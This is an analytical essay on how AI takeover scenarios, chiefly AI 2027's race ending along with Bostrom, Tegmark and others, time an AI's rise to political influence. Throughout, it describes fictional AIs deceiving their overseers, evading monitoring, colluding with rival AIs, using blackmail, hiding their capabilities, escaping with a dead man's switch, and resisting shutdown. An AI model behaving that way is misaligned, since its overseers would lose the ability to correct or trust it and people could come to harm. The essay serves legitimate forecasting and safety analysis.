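# How AI takeover and takeoff scenarios depict the speed of gaining political influence

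## What the scenarios are and how their political timelines can be compared

A scenario about advanced AI is a dated or ordered story of how the technology could develop. Philosophers, forecasters and government offices have published them, and in many, an AI or the people who control one gain power over a government. They differ greatly on how long that would take. In *AI 2027*, which the small forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a superintelligent AI begins advising Cabinet-level US officials in December 2027 and becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials "within a few months". In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk drawn from his work with Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The two Princeton researchers also think people will continue to control AI systems and decide how to use them, as they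 explain in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay in Asterisk that they wrote with members of the AI 2027 team. If they are right, an AI may never hold the advisory role that AI 2027 describes.

Superintelligence means an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In AI 2027 this takes most of one year, though the AI Futures Project team thought a pace up to five times faster or slower was plausible. At those extremes, a one-year takeoff would instead last ten weeks or five years. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers intended. Superpersuasion is the ability to change people's beliefs or actions far better than the best human persuaders can. In some scenarios the AI needs superpersuasion, while in others ordinary lobbying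 done very well is enough.

Institutional lag is the time a government needs to decide on, authorise, fund and carry out a step, even when its leaders want to take it. A defence minister may want a new software system this spring and still wait until next year for the contract. Fast scenarios also include some institutional lag. In AI 2027, the Pentagon adopts AI slowly during 2026 because of its procurement process.

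### Forecasts, illustrative stories and recommendations

Authors write scenarios for different purposes, and the purpose affects how much a date is worth.

A forecast, such as AI 2027, is a claim about what will probably happen, and later events can prove it wrong. The AI 2027 team gave "predictive accuracy" as the goal, denied that the story was a recommendation, and offered to bet against people who disagreed. An illustrative story shows how something could happen, with no claim that it is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included one in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with another. A recommendation describes what its writers want to happen. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, published one called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

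An illustrative story is weaker evidence about speed than a forecast. A forecaster who writes "four months" has ruled out four years, or at least called it less likely. Someone illustrating a mechanism may choose four months because a short story is easier to follow. If the true figure turned out to be ten years, the forecaster would be wrong, but the illustrator might still be right about the mechanism.

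Researchers also choose illustrative scenarios for reasons that have little to do with likelihood. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of stories from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is unusually open about this. CFG listed 25 factors that could shape AI's development, kept nine, and treated each as something that either happens or does not, which gave 512 combinations. It dropped those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten. One dropped combination had powerful AI models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse. CFG says it left this one out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

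That is a sensible way to prepare officials for trouble, but the share of scenarios in such a set that end fast is not the probability of a fast ending. The same is true of GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, in which the British government's science office combined six uncertainties into five contrasting futures.

Another weakness of the dates in a recommendation is that they depend on people following it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan as "a wish list" but also presents it as plausible enough to aim for, so its political dates make a modest claim about what governments could manage if they tried.

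AI 2027 deserves more weight than scenarios that aren't meant as forecasts, but its political dates are still uncertain. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team thought there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly. The team also considered everything after 2026 much less grounded, because until then they could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. By late 2027 they were guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than themselves, which they compared to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The AI gains its influence in Washington entirely after 2026, so the months given for it are careful guesses and less certain than their precision suggests.

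### What tabletop exercises can show about governments

Some of those guesses came from role play. The AI Futures Project team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI policy or AI engineering. (The organisation's AI Futures Project's *About Us* page has a vaguer count, "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of participants.)

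A tabletop exercise is a game in which each player takes the role of a person or organisation with a stake in a crisis and decides what they would do. This one lasts four hours and takes 8 to 14 people. Play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence, but the politics vary a good deal. In some, inattentive governments cede power to the leading company, and a few lead to a world war.

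Games like this are good for finding moves that a lone author would miss, and they can expose clashes of interest that recur whoever is playing. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on a similar game, Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI firms. Its developers found that the firms usually ended up in a race, and that they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes turned to military action. These findings suggest what people in such positions might want to do, and they are more believable when the players have worked in Congress or at an AI company.

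The games don't show how long a real government would need. Each one covers months of events in four hours, so the player who speaks for the President can announce an emergency order and have it take effect by the next turn, without lawyers redrafting it or a committee delaying it. This format removes most institutional delay before anyone makes a decision. The starting point removes more, because the players begin with a crisis that a real administration would first have to recognise and argue about. Twenty-five such games shouldn't be treated as 25 observations of a government at work. Their endings also vary so much that they give little support to any single political path.

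### Five levels of influence, and the time to reach them

"Political influence" can mean anything from a returned phone call to a dictatorship. Two authors may seem to disagree about speed when they are timing different things, so it helps to separate five levels:

1. Access: officials listen to the AI. A salesman has access once he gets an appointment.
2. Reliance: officials struggle to do their work without it. An office relies on its payroll software if nobody gets paid on the day it fails.
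3. Routine deference: officials adopt its advice without checking. Many drivers treat satellite navigation this way.
4. Formal authority: law gives its decisions force. Someone with power of attorney can sign a contract for a relative, and the signature binds.
5. Irreversible control: nobody can take the power back. A founder who has sold most of her company can still complain at meetings, but she cannot undo the sale.

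Writers on AI usually use "takeover" to mean the point after which humans, or all humans outside a small group, can no longer reverse their loss of power.

An AI need not reach these levels in order. A group with an army of autonomous weapons could seize irreversible control without first advising officials, and a parliament could give formal authority to a system that civil servants distrust. In AI 2027, the AI reaches reliance and then routine deference while still needing permission for high-level decisions. One would expect formal authority to draw the strongest objections, and in their joint essay for Asterisk, both rival camps opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control over government decision-making.

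Time to influence is how long an AI in a scenario takes to get from a stated ability to a stated level of political influence. Both points need to be specified, because changing either one changes the length of time. In AI 2027, a superhuman programmer appears in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. The AI becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials about a year after the superhuman programmer appears, which is a few months after superintelligence. A critic who finds a few months absurd and a defender who finds a year reasonable could be measuring the same events from different starting points.

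This interval is also separate from the date when the AI arrives. When AI 2027 came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI able to do virtually everything humans can. By November 2025, their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Those revisions concern only the arrival date, and a scenario could be years out on that date but roughly right about how quickly officials would come to depend on the AI afterwards.

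### Fast AI, fast trust and fast law

The idea that an AI could gain political power within months usually combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: AI improves fast, people come to trust it fast, and offices and laws change fast.

An invented example shows how AI capability, trust and law can change at different speeds. In January a company releases an AI that judges building applications better than any human planner, and by June a new version makes half as many mistakes. A county planning office buys it. The head of the office remembers an earlier computer system that lost a year of records, so she has her staff check every draft line by line, and an application takes as long as it did before. Even if a draft is perfect, the law requires a vote by an elected committee, which meets every six weeks. The legislature could change that law, but its next session doesn't start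 until the following February. After a year the AI has improved a great deal, but the staff trust it hardly more than they did in January and the law hasn't changed.

If the committee members started privately asking the AI how they should vote, it would settle most applications, even though no law had changed and it still had no formal authority. This is why scenarios with short political timelines tend to have the AI gain influence through advice. Advice can spread through an office without waiting for a legislature, so long as the people there trust it, while anything that needs a budget, a statute or a treaty still has to wait.

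Scenario writers sometimes make similar distinctions. CFG's list of factors had separate entries for a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from doing half of AI research to superintelligence in under a month; quick uptake, with more than a billion people using AI every week; and a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions. CFG did regard uptake as largely a consequence of ability, which is partly right, since people adopt tools that work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise argues against "speed limits" on AI progress and separately against the view that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed, a question the first argument doesn't settle.

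### The scenarios to be compared

The other large difference between the accounts is who gains power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines partly on this basis. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Under the extinction doctrine, the AI itself would escape human control, either in a sudden takeover or as people hand over one function after another. Under the replacement doctrine, AI would do much of today's human work without overturning the political order. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the doctrines are not sharp.

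Several works fit the scheme only loosely. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider leaders who use AI to seize power in their own country, whereas the dominance doctrine is mostly about rival states. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and Paul Christiano, in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), describe humans losing control without any single AI plotting to take it. *AI as Normal Technology* is an argued forecast with no storyline. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes its thesis as "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow". Applying that thesis to power over governments requires a further inference, though a natural one.

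| Scenario | Author and year | Kind | Who gains power | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Bostrom, 2014 | Illustrative story | A misaligned AI | Hidden preparation, then superior technology |
| *Life 3.0*, opening story | Tegmark, 2017 | Illustrative story | A small team that controls an AI | Business profits, media and politics |
| *What Failure Looks Like* | Christiano, 2019 | Illustrative story | Many AI systems | Growing dependence on systems that people cannot correct |
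| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI Futures Project, 2025 | Forecast | A misaligned AI | Advice to officials, then military and industrial work |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025 | Illustrative story | Heads of government, officers or company leaders | AI in place of the people whose help a coup once needed |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Illustrative story | AI systems collectively | Replacement of people in the economy, culture and the state |
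| *AI as Normal Technology* | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Forecast | No AI; people stay in charge | Slow adoption |
| *Advanced AI Possible Futures* | CFG, 2025 | Illustrative stories | Differs between endings | Differs between endings |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project, 2026 | Recommendation | Governments keep control | A US–Chinese agreement to slow AI development |

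## Influence within months: the race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge at a committee vote in October 2027. In the race ending, a misaligned AI becomes the American government's main adviser within months and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the vote goes the other way and humans keep control. The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company with a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain names its models Agent-1 to Agent-5, and each helps build its successor.

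### From the first briefings to the October vote

At the start of 2027, only 50 government officials know the full abilities of OpenBrain's Agent-2, 15 of them in the White House, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes to the scenario. In February the company presents the model to the National Security Council and the Defense Department. Officials care most about its use in cyberwarfare, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

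A Cabinet official suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but others think it is too early, and a staffer drafts a memo with the options. Advisers from the tech industry warn the President that nationalisation would destroy what makes the company valuable. He listens to them and settles for stricter security terms in its Pentagon contract. China steals Agent-2 soon afterwards, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

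OpenBrain tries to win over the White House because nobody else could stop it. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider Congress and the courts too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to do so. The White House can also help the company, for example by cutting red tape or overriding state laws.

By May the President has seen an early version of Agent-3. He and his advisers agree that human-level AI is probably imminent but disagree about what that means, and they concentrate on security. In July OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the President is already on its side. By August he wonders whether the AIs are flattering him and will later betray him, as people have done throughout his career. OpenBrain tells him that the AIs are fully obedient.

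In AI 2027, the AIs themselves have done little of this political work. Officials have mostly heard about the new models from the company, though some agencies have tried older ones for surveillance and data analysis. The first sign of deference to the AIs appears inside OpenBrain, where managers start asking Agent-3 for strategic advice in June, including on how to handle the government. They are sceptical at first but come to trust it as its short-term decisions turn out well. Agent-3 is less useful where the effects of a decision are hard to judge, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear.

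In October a whistleblower gives the New York Times a memo in which OpenBrain's researchers warn that Agent-4 may be misaligned. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House amends OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest.

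The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and monitoring, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

AI 2027 does not describe any AI lobbying for the committee's decision not to slow down. The human members reach it on their own because they fear China and have a lot invested in the project, which makes it one of the easier political steps in the story to believe. The vote is also close, and if two members had switched sides, the committee would have voted 6–4 to slow down, as it does in the other ending.

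### Agent-5 in Washington

In the chapter "Superhuman Politicking", OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November, running 400,000 copies with a shared memory. Agent-5 uses the company's emails and chat messages to work out what evidence would make the Oversight Committee slow down and what would make it more trusting. It then suppresses the first kind and supplies the second. Monitoring fails to catch this, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more freedom to develop products, lobby the government, help with defence research and carry out cyberattacks on China.

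That same month, the Chinese leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

In December 2027, Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5. Separate copies run on secure servers for classified work. Almost all of these people talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, though it still needs permission for high-level decisions.

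It then convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case to Beijing about America. Both countries set up special economic zones, where they waive ordinary regulation to speed up building and production. AI acts as central planner in the zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

In 2029 the United States and China agree to end the arms race and replace both sides' AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The AIs have secretly made a bargain at humanity's expense. Politicians still go to work, but their institutions are "too thoroughly captured" to resist. In early 2030 Consensus-1 gets permission to build where people live, and in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons.

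The table places these steps on the five levels of influence.

| Date | Step in the story | Level of influence |
|---|---|---|
| February to August 2027 | OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2 and Agent-3 | Barely access; the company does the talking |
| November 2027 | The Oversight Committee welcomes Agent-5's proposals, and OpenBrain gives it more autonomy | Access, through a committee that includes government staff |
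| December 2027 | Cabinet-level officials, leading legislators and commanders consult it daily | Access, with reliance beginning |
| Early 2028 | It is a trusted adviser to most senior officials | Reliance |
| Mid-2028 | Authorities almost always accept its recommendations | Routine deference |
| Second half of 2028 | AI plans the special economic zones, and commanders accept taking humans out of the loop | Formal authority, within limits |
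| 2029 | Consensus-1 replaces both countries' systems, with political institutions already captured | Irreversible control |
| 2030 | It expands into inhabited areas, then kills almost everyone | Irreversible control |

Only one row involves formal authority, and classifying it that way is a judgement call. AI 2027 has the AI run the zones but never describes a law that gives it the power to do so.

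### Losing control while still holding the plug

The narrator dates the loss of control much earlier than the table does, calling December 2027 "probably the last month" in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. This is about a month after OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally and at least six months before Agent-5 receives any formal authority.

This is a strange date to choose, because AI 2027 acknowledges that humans could still switch Agent-5 off. Agent-5 considers an overt coup in December but decides against it, since people could probably still "pull the plug" and they have nuclear weapons. The humans have lost the will to use that power, because everyone who could order a shutdown now spends hours a day taking advice from Agent-5 and would rely on it when deciding whether to shut it down.

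So the date depends on a strong prediction that nothing after New Year 2028 will change enough minds. A public failure or a defecting official might change them, and so might the presidential election in November 2028, whose winner is due to take office the following January. AI 2027 discusses that election in its slowdown ending but never mentions it in the race ending. One possible reply is that every serious candidate would be using Agent-5 too, since officials in the story who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who don't. But a new administration brings in people with a motive to distrust whatever their predecessors relied on, and the race ending would be more useful if it showed how Agent-5 keeps its influence over them.

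### Influence first, factories later

Officials start deferring to Agent-5 before it has a robot army or many factories, and it uses this influence to get them built. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the first superintelligences would exist in data centres in a world that had otherwise hardly changed, so they would need money, factories and government support to build anything. He expects them to get all three, because investors would want a share and no government would accept economic growth of 25% a year if China might be managing 50%. He adds that an AI can use persuasion before it has automated anything, including to win support for its plans to automate.

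When Agent-5 most needs permission, it has little to threaten anyone with, so hesitant officials can delay everything that comes later. In the story, Agent-5 goes from direct access to routine deference in about six months. If that took three years and nothing else changed, robot production would reach a million a month in 2031.

Slower factory construction would push the takeover in AI 2027 past 2030, but the political dates up to mid-2028 could stay the same. Alexander doubts that factories could go up as fast as his co-authors think, though he admits that he has only vague heuristics to set against their research. He compares the build-up with Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the US government during the Second World War, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the original request. By his account, AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence could manage a similar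 conversion in about a year, while a note in the scenario puts the whole process at about five times wartime speed.

### Why officials go along with it

Agent-5 gains influence mainly because its advice is good. For the officials who use it, it is like the best employee anyone has ever had, working at a hundred times normal speed. It appears on video as a charismatic avatar and is better company than any human.

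Officials who use Agent-5 outperform rivals who don't, whether those rivals refuse on principle or can't be bothered. This helps explain how influence could spread so quickly, because the AI doesn't have to win over each official separately. A senator who distrusts it would still face an opponent with better-prepared speeches and vote counts.

Agent-5 also trades favours. It tells one official that a certain senator is interested in something and might support the official's agenda if they worked with her. Human aides often do this too, but unlike Agent-5, they don't usually talk to the whole Cabinet and the leaders of Congress on the same day. Otherwise it slants its advice slightly and mostly follows the rules. It may use blackmail, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out.

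China comes up in almost every decision. Fear of losing the race helps to win the October vote, block the treaty offer in November and persuade the generals in 2028. With DeepCent two or three months behind, officials can treat even a short delay as a defeat. Agent-5 also seems very persuasive because it usually proposes what officials already want. The Oversight Committee has already decided that things are probably fine, and the President wants to win.

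### Could a typical lobbyist have done it?

In the scenario's box on superpersuasion, the AI Futures Project team say that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma as "a typical corporate lobbyist". They don't claim that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. Alexander reports that the team "weakly" predicted superpersuasion and that leaving it out wouldn't change much.

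The political events of November 2027 mostly don't seem to require superhuman persuasion. A competent lobbyist could persuade a committee to continue with something it had already approved, and OpenBrain's human leaders talk the President out of a pause. However, Agent-5 controls all the evidence the committee has about it, and no lobbyist has that control over the evidence about a client. This part of the plot requires superhuman technical deception, however skilled Agent-5 is at politics.

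The claim is harder to accept for the months that follow. A typical lobbyist gets half an hour with a senator, who knows who is paying him and discounts what he says. Agent-5 gets hours a day with almost the entire leadership of the country, so something besides a lobbyist's political skills must explain its access. In the box, AI 2027 attributes that access to Agent-5's usefulness, which is still superhuman even without superhuman charm. Agent-5 gives better and faster advice than anyone else and is better at predicting events.

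On that reading, the AI gains influence quickly because officials want it and increasingly rely on it. Showing that officials would be slow to depend on even a superb adviser would therefore weaken AI 2027 much more than proving that superpersuasion is impossible.

Officials may be slow to accept an AI's recommendations on big decisions, even if they use it all day for drafting and analysis. They would want a track record first, and in six months they could only get one for decisions that show results within that time. It may take years to learn whether a rival's peace offer was sincere or a weapons programme was necessary. Agent-3 had the same problem at OpenBrain, where it earned trust on short-term decisions but was less help with the rest. By mid-2028 the officials have excellent briefings and a booming economy to go on, and many people would generalise from those, perhaps wrongly. Still,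 it is a lot to expect a whole government to accept the AI's recommendations "almost always" so soon.

Alexander argues that superpersuasion is possible. He suggests that Bill Clinton's charm is like Usain Bolt's speed. Both men are at the far end of a bell curve, and where the curve ends depends on how many people there are, so it would be an odd coincidence if the most charming human were at the limit of what is possible. This is a fair reason not to assume that the best humans are at that limit, but it doesn't show how far beyond them it is. Persuasion, unlike sprinting, also depends on the listener. Clinton at his best couldn't win over most committed Republicans, who had their own interests and advisers, and an AI would meet some of the same resistance.

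### Which delays stay in the story

The scenario accounts for bureaucracy. Pentagon procurement is slow in 2026, employees stop the White House from replacing their boss, and security clearances take up to two months even when the government expedites them. In 2028 new medicines arrive every week, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews them faster than ever before, though the process is still "excruciatingly slow". Agent-5 also puts success far ahead of speed, so although it dominates Washington by mid-2028, it waits another two years before killing anyone.

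Delays in government adoption also disappear. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027, and by December the Cabinet is using it, with versions cleared to handle secrets. A year earlier, the Pentagon was struggling to integrate much simpler systems. By late 2027 the contract is in place, the company's staff have their clearances, and the White House is desperate, which could explain some of the difference.

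The special economic zones are harder to believe. They would need land and exemptions from many federal and state rules, and they would surely face lawsuits. Yet in the scenario they are full of working factories within about six months. AI 2027 also does not mention the Senate when it describes how the 2029 agreement with China is concluded.

These omissions matter because AI 2027 depends on Congress being too slow to stop OpenBrain in 2027, yet a year later, when the country needs new zones exempt from ordinary regulation, that slowness no longer seems to be an obstacle. This is partly defensible. A President can do a lot through contracts and emergency powers before Congress reacts, and in the story a contract amendment creates the Oversight Committee without a new law. Delay also tends to favour whoever is already moving. But spending on a wartime scale and setting aside statutes are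 jobs for the same slow legislature. Either Agent-5's friends in Congress have learned to pass laws faster than they ever did before, or the President is acting without them and nobody objects. AI 2027 should have specified which, since the date of the robot economy depends on it.

### What critics dispute

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month commentary by Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. Harms expects events to move a little more slowly than in the scenario, but with "the same major beats". He agrees that once Agent-5 can influence the people meant to control it, it has basically won, and he picks out the President's nod in November as the moment to notice.

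Harms's disagreements with AI 2027 are more informative than his agreement, which shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, used to do research at the same institute as Harms, and Harms starts from many of the same assumptions about AI.

Harms thinks that plenty of serious people would dismiss the newspaper story about the October leak as hyperbole and that other news would soon crowd it out. He notes that if a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, the great majority still aren't taking it seriously. He is also puzzled that OpenBrain has 25% approval and 60% disapproval in July 2027 of the scenario, because he would expect AI companies to be better at public relations. If he is right, Agent-5 has less opposition to overcome than in the scenario, and the political timeline becomes easier to believe.

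Harms relies more on superpersuasion than the AI Futures Project team does. In his version, models like Agent-5 arrive in 2028 and use it to enlist as many people as possible, especially leaders. Opponents of AI become a minority and then keep quiet for fear of being shunned. He thinks the treaty with China could come in 2028, a year earlier than in AI 2027, and he isn't sure there would be any special economic zones, since the AI might persuade people to let it build wherever it liked. This answers the complaint about missing legislation, but only by giving the AI a power that the team deliberately avoided depending on. His scenario would therefore need more revision than theirs if superpersuasion turns out to be impossible.

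Harms also disagrees that the AI would stay in its data centre and wait for people to trust it, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. He thinks it would have read AI 2027 and seen how vulnerable it was, so it would copy itself elsewhere and set up a dead man's switch, some damaging act that would follow automatically if OpenBrain shut it down. If a scandal did get it shut down, he expects it to campaign for recognition as a person, and he expects countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia to offer it a home in return for its help.

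The AI Futures Project team considered escape but thought it less likely, because someone would eventually notice and the AI would lose more than it gained. They accepted that they could be wrong. An escape could greatly affect how fast an AI gains political influence. An AI with a foreign host could bargain with Washington without first earning anyone's trust. But news of an escape in 2027 would make it much harder for Agent-5 to become the Cabinet's favourite adviser that December.

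A sceptic might also doubt that an AI would have extraordinary political skill in its first year or so as a superintelligence. Alex Kastner, who wrote a related scenario in which Agent-5 is superhuman at politics, tentatively suggests that the skill of the best human politicians might be enough if the AI also knew in great detail what everyone involved wanted and knew. This is still more than a typical lobbyist has, and the detailed knowledge is the harder requirement to meet. Agent-5 gets that knowledge by talking to everyone who matters for hours a day, so Kastner's answer also assumes that officials quickly take to using Agent-5.

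Finally, Harms objected to giving one company such a clear lead, since he saw no obvious frontrunner. The AI Futures Project has since moved some way towards his view. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead in early 2026, and gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. A nervous official could then ask one company's AI to check another's advice, which nobody in the race ending of AI 2027 can do. The three companies would also be competing to get their AI into her office first.

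## Superintelligence that manipulates society or bypasses it

In AI 2027, Agent-5 gets its factories because officials agree to let it build them. Earlier writers on superintelligence mostly thought that such a capable AI wouldn't need their agreement. It might manipulate people well enough to make institutions act whenever it wanted, or it might develop its own technology and bypass institutions altogether. If these writers are right, slow institutions would do little to delay a takeover, and a superintelligence might need even less time than the few months Agent-5 spends winning over Washington.

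### Social manipulation as one of six superpowers

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known version of this claim. It lists six tasks that would matter to an AI seeking power: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. An AI good enough at one of them has the matching "superpower".

Bostrom lists three uses for the social manipulation superpower. An AI could recruit human supporters, talk the people guarding it into letting it out, and persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action. Only the last is clearly political, so influence over governments is a small part of his account.

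According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on superpowers, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the social manipulation superpower would therefore be better at politics than all the world's parties, advertisers and diplomats working together. The AI 2027 team, by contrast, thought their story would still work if the AI had the political skills of a typical lobbyist.

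Bostrom's AI doesn't have to start out persuasive. If it can improve its own intelligence, it can use that ability to gain the other five. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a different order in October 2023, when he wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The order matters a good deal for politics. An AI that gains every ability at once has little reason to bother with a senator. One that is brilliant at persuasion and mediocre at engineering would need the senator badly, and it would have to win him over while people could still switch it off. (Experiments on AI persuasion, which a later section covers, bear more directly on Altman's version than on Bostrom's.)

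### Four phases, with politics in one of them

Bostrom divides his takeover scenario into four phases. During "pre-criticality", researchers build an AI that can improve itself but still relies on them for most of the work. Recursive self-improvement begins once the AI is better at AI design than they are, and by the end of this phase it is far more intelligent than humanity as a whole. During covert preparation, the AI makes a plan, hides how capable it has become and acts docile while it acquires money, computing power and human helpers. In the last phase, overt implementation, it is strong enough to drop the secrecy, and it may begin by eliminating anyone who could oppose it.

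Politics comes up mainly during covert preparation, when the AI might buy influence along with other services. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence could gain power by "hijacking political processes", but he thinks this may be "unnecessarily slow" compared with building its own infrastructure, which wouldn't have to wait for people to think and act. He also doubts it would need much human help, since a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough to get it through the covert phase.

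This AI could go straight to irreversible control without passing through the other four levels of influence, and officials might never have heard of it.

Bostrom doesn't say how long the phases would last. He comes closest when he suggests that the AI's construction projects could cover the Earth's surface "within days or weeks" of starting, but he warns readers not to fixate on such details, which he considers unknowable. He adds that any concrete scenario can at best set a lower bound on how quickly a superintelligence could reach its goal. In other words, if a human can think of a plan that takes a year, a superintelligence could do at least that well and might do much better.

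That reasoning is sound only if the human's plan would work in a year. If a step would take ten years in practice, or fail, the plan sets no useful bound. So Bostrom's principle can't replace checking whether each step in a scenario is possible in the time allowed.

### How much politics fits into a takeoff

Bostrom does discuss politics at some length when he considers how much time people would have to respond. He distinguishes three speeds of takeoff.

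| Takeoff | Duration | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing except carry out simple actions that they had planned in advance |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing laws and institutions, with little time to analyse the situation and none to build new systems |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try one approach after another, train experts, organise campaigns, negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them |

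A fast takeoff could be over before anyone noticed it. In a moderate one, a small group of insiders might keep the project secret, though a government whose intelligence agencies were watching could nationalise it or shut it down. Bostrom also expects turmoil. Laid-off workers might hold mass protests and win higher benefits or a guaranteed income, and small groups might gain influence out of proportion to their size. He thinks a slow takeoff is improbable and expects that if a takeoff happens at all, it will probably be explosive.

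AI 2027 fits the moderate row quite well. Its takeoff lasts most of a year, and the government responds mainly with tools it already has, such as a contract it can amend. But Bostrom's categories suit his main subject, the growth of machine intelligence, better than they suit governments, because "months or years" is a wide range in politics. A takeoff of four months might fall between two sessions of a legislature, while one of four years would include a presidential election and several budgets.

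In his formula for that growth, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is how much skilled effort goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. He argues that recalcitrance could be low for an AI because a programmer, or the AI itself, can rewrite software quickly.

Bostrom thinks human organisations are hard to improve. People already put a vast effort into making them work better, and he estimates that humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of per cent a year as a result. He thinks even radical reform could produce only a slow takeoff, because the people who run organisations are "confined to work on human timescales". This explains why his AI avoids the political route. If he is right, an AI that worked through a government would be held to roughly the government's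 pace, and it could move at machine speed only by going around the government.

### The Omega team's route to world government

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story in which a superintelligence helps people gain political power. In the story, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*, a secret group inside a technology company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus. They keep it disconnected from the internet because they fear it might escape, and they use its advice to take over the world themselves. They are idealists who think someone worse will do it if they don't.

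Tegmark dates the early steps almost to the hour.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Months before launch | The Omegas create thousands of false online accounts and set up shell companies |
| Friday, 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. | Prometheus redesigns itself until it far surpasses their tests |
| Friday evening | It starts earning money from small online tasks and doubles the stake every eight hours |
| Sunday | Earnings have levelled off at about $1 million a day, and Prometheus finishes its first animated film |
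| The next Friday | The Omegas open a film and television website |
| One month after the site opens | Revenue reaches $10 million a day |
| Two months | The site overtakes Netflix |
| Three months | Revenue passes $100 million a day |
| Within a year of launch | Free news channels open around the world |
| Within two years | Secret factories make better computer hardware than anyone has had before |
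| About two years | Most of the work of gaining trust is complete, and persuasion begins |
| No date | Parties with the Omegas' programme win landslides in one country after another |
| No date | A charitable alliance of their companies takes over the work of governments |

The Omegas run their news channels at a loss and without advertising. They hire the best journalists, expose local corruption and cover regions that other broadcasters neglect. In a divided country, they give each political faction its own channel, and the channels appear to have separate owners. Where a government censors the news, they comply at first, and Prometheus advises them on which politicians to flatter and whom to bribe.

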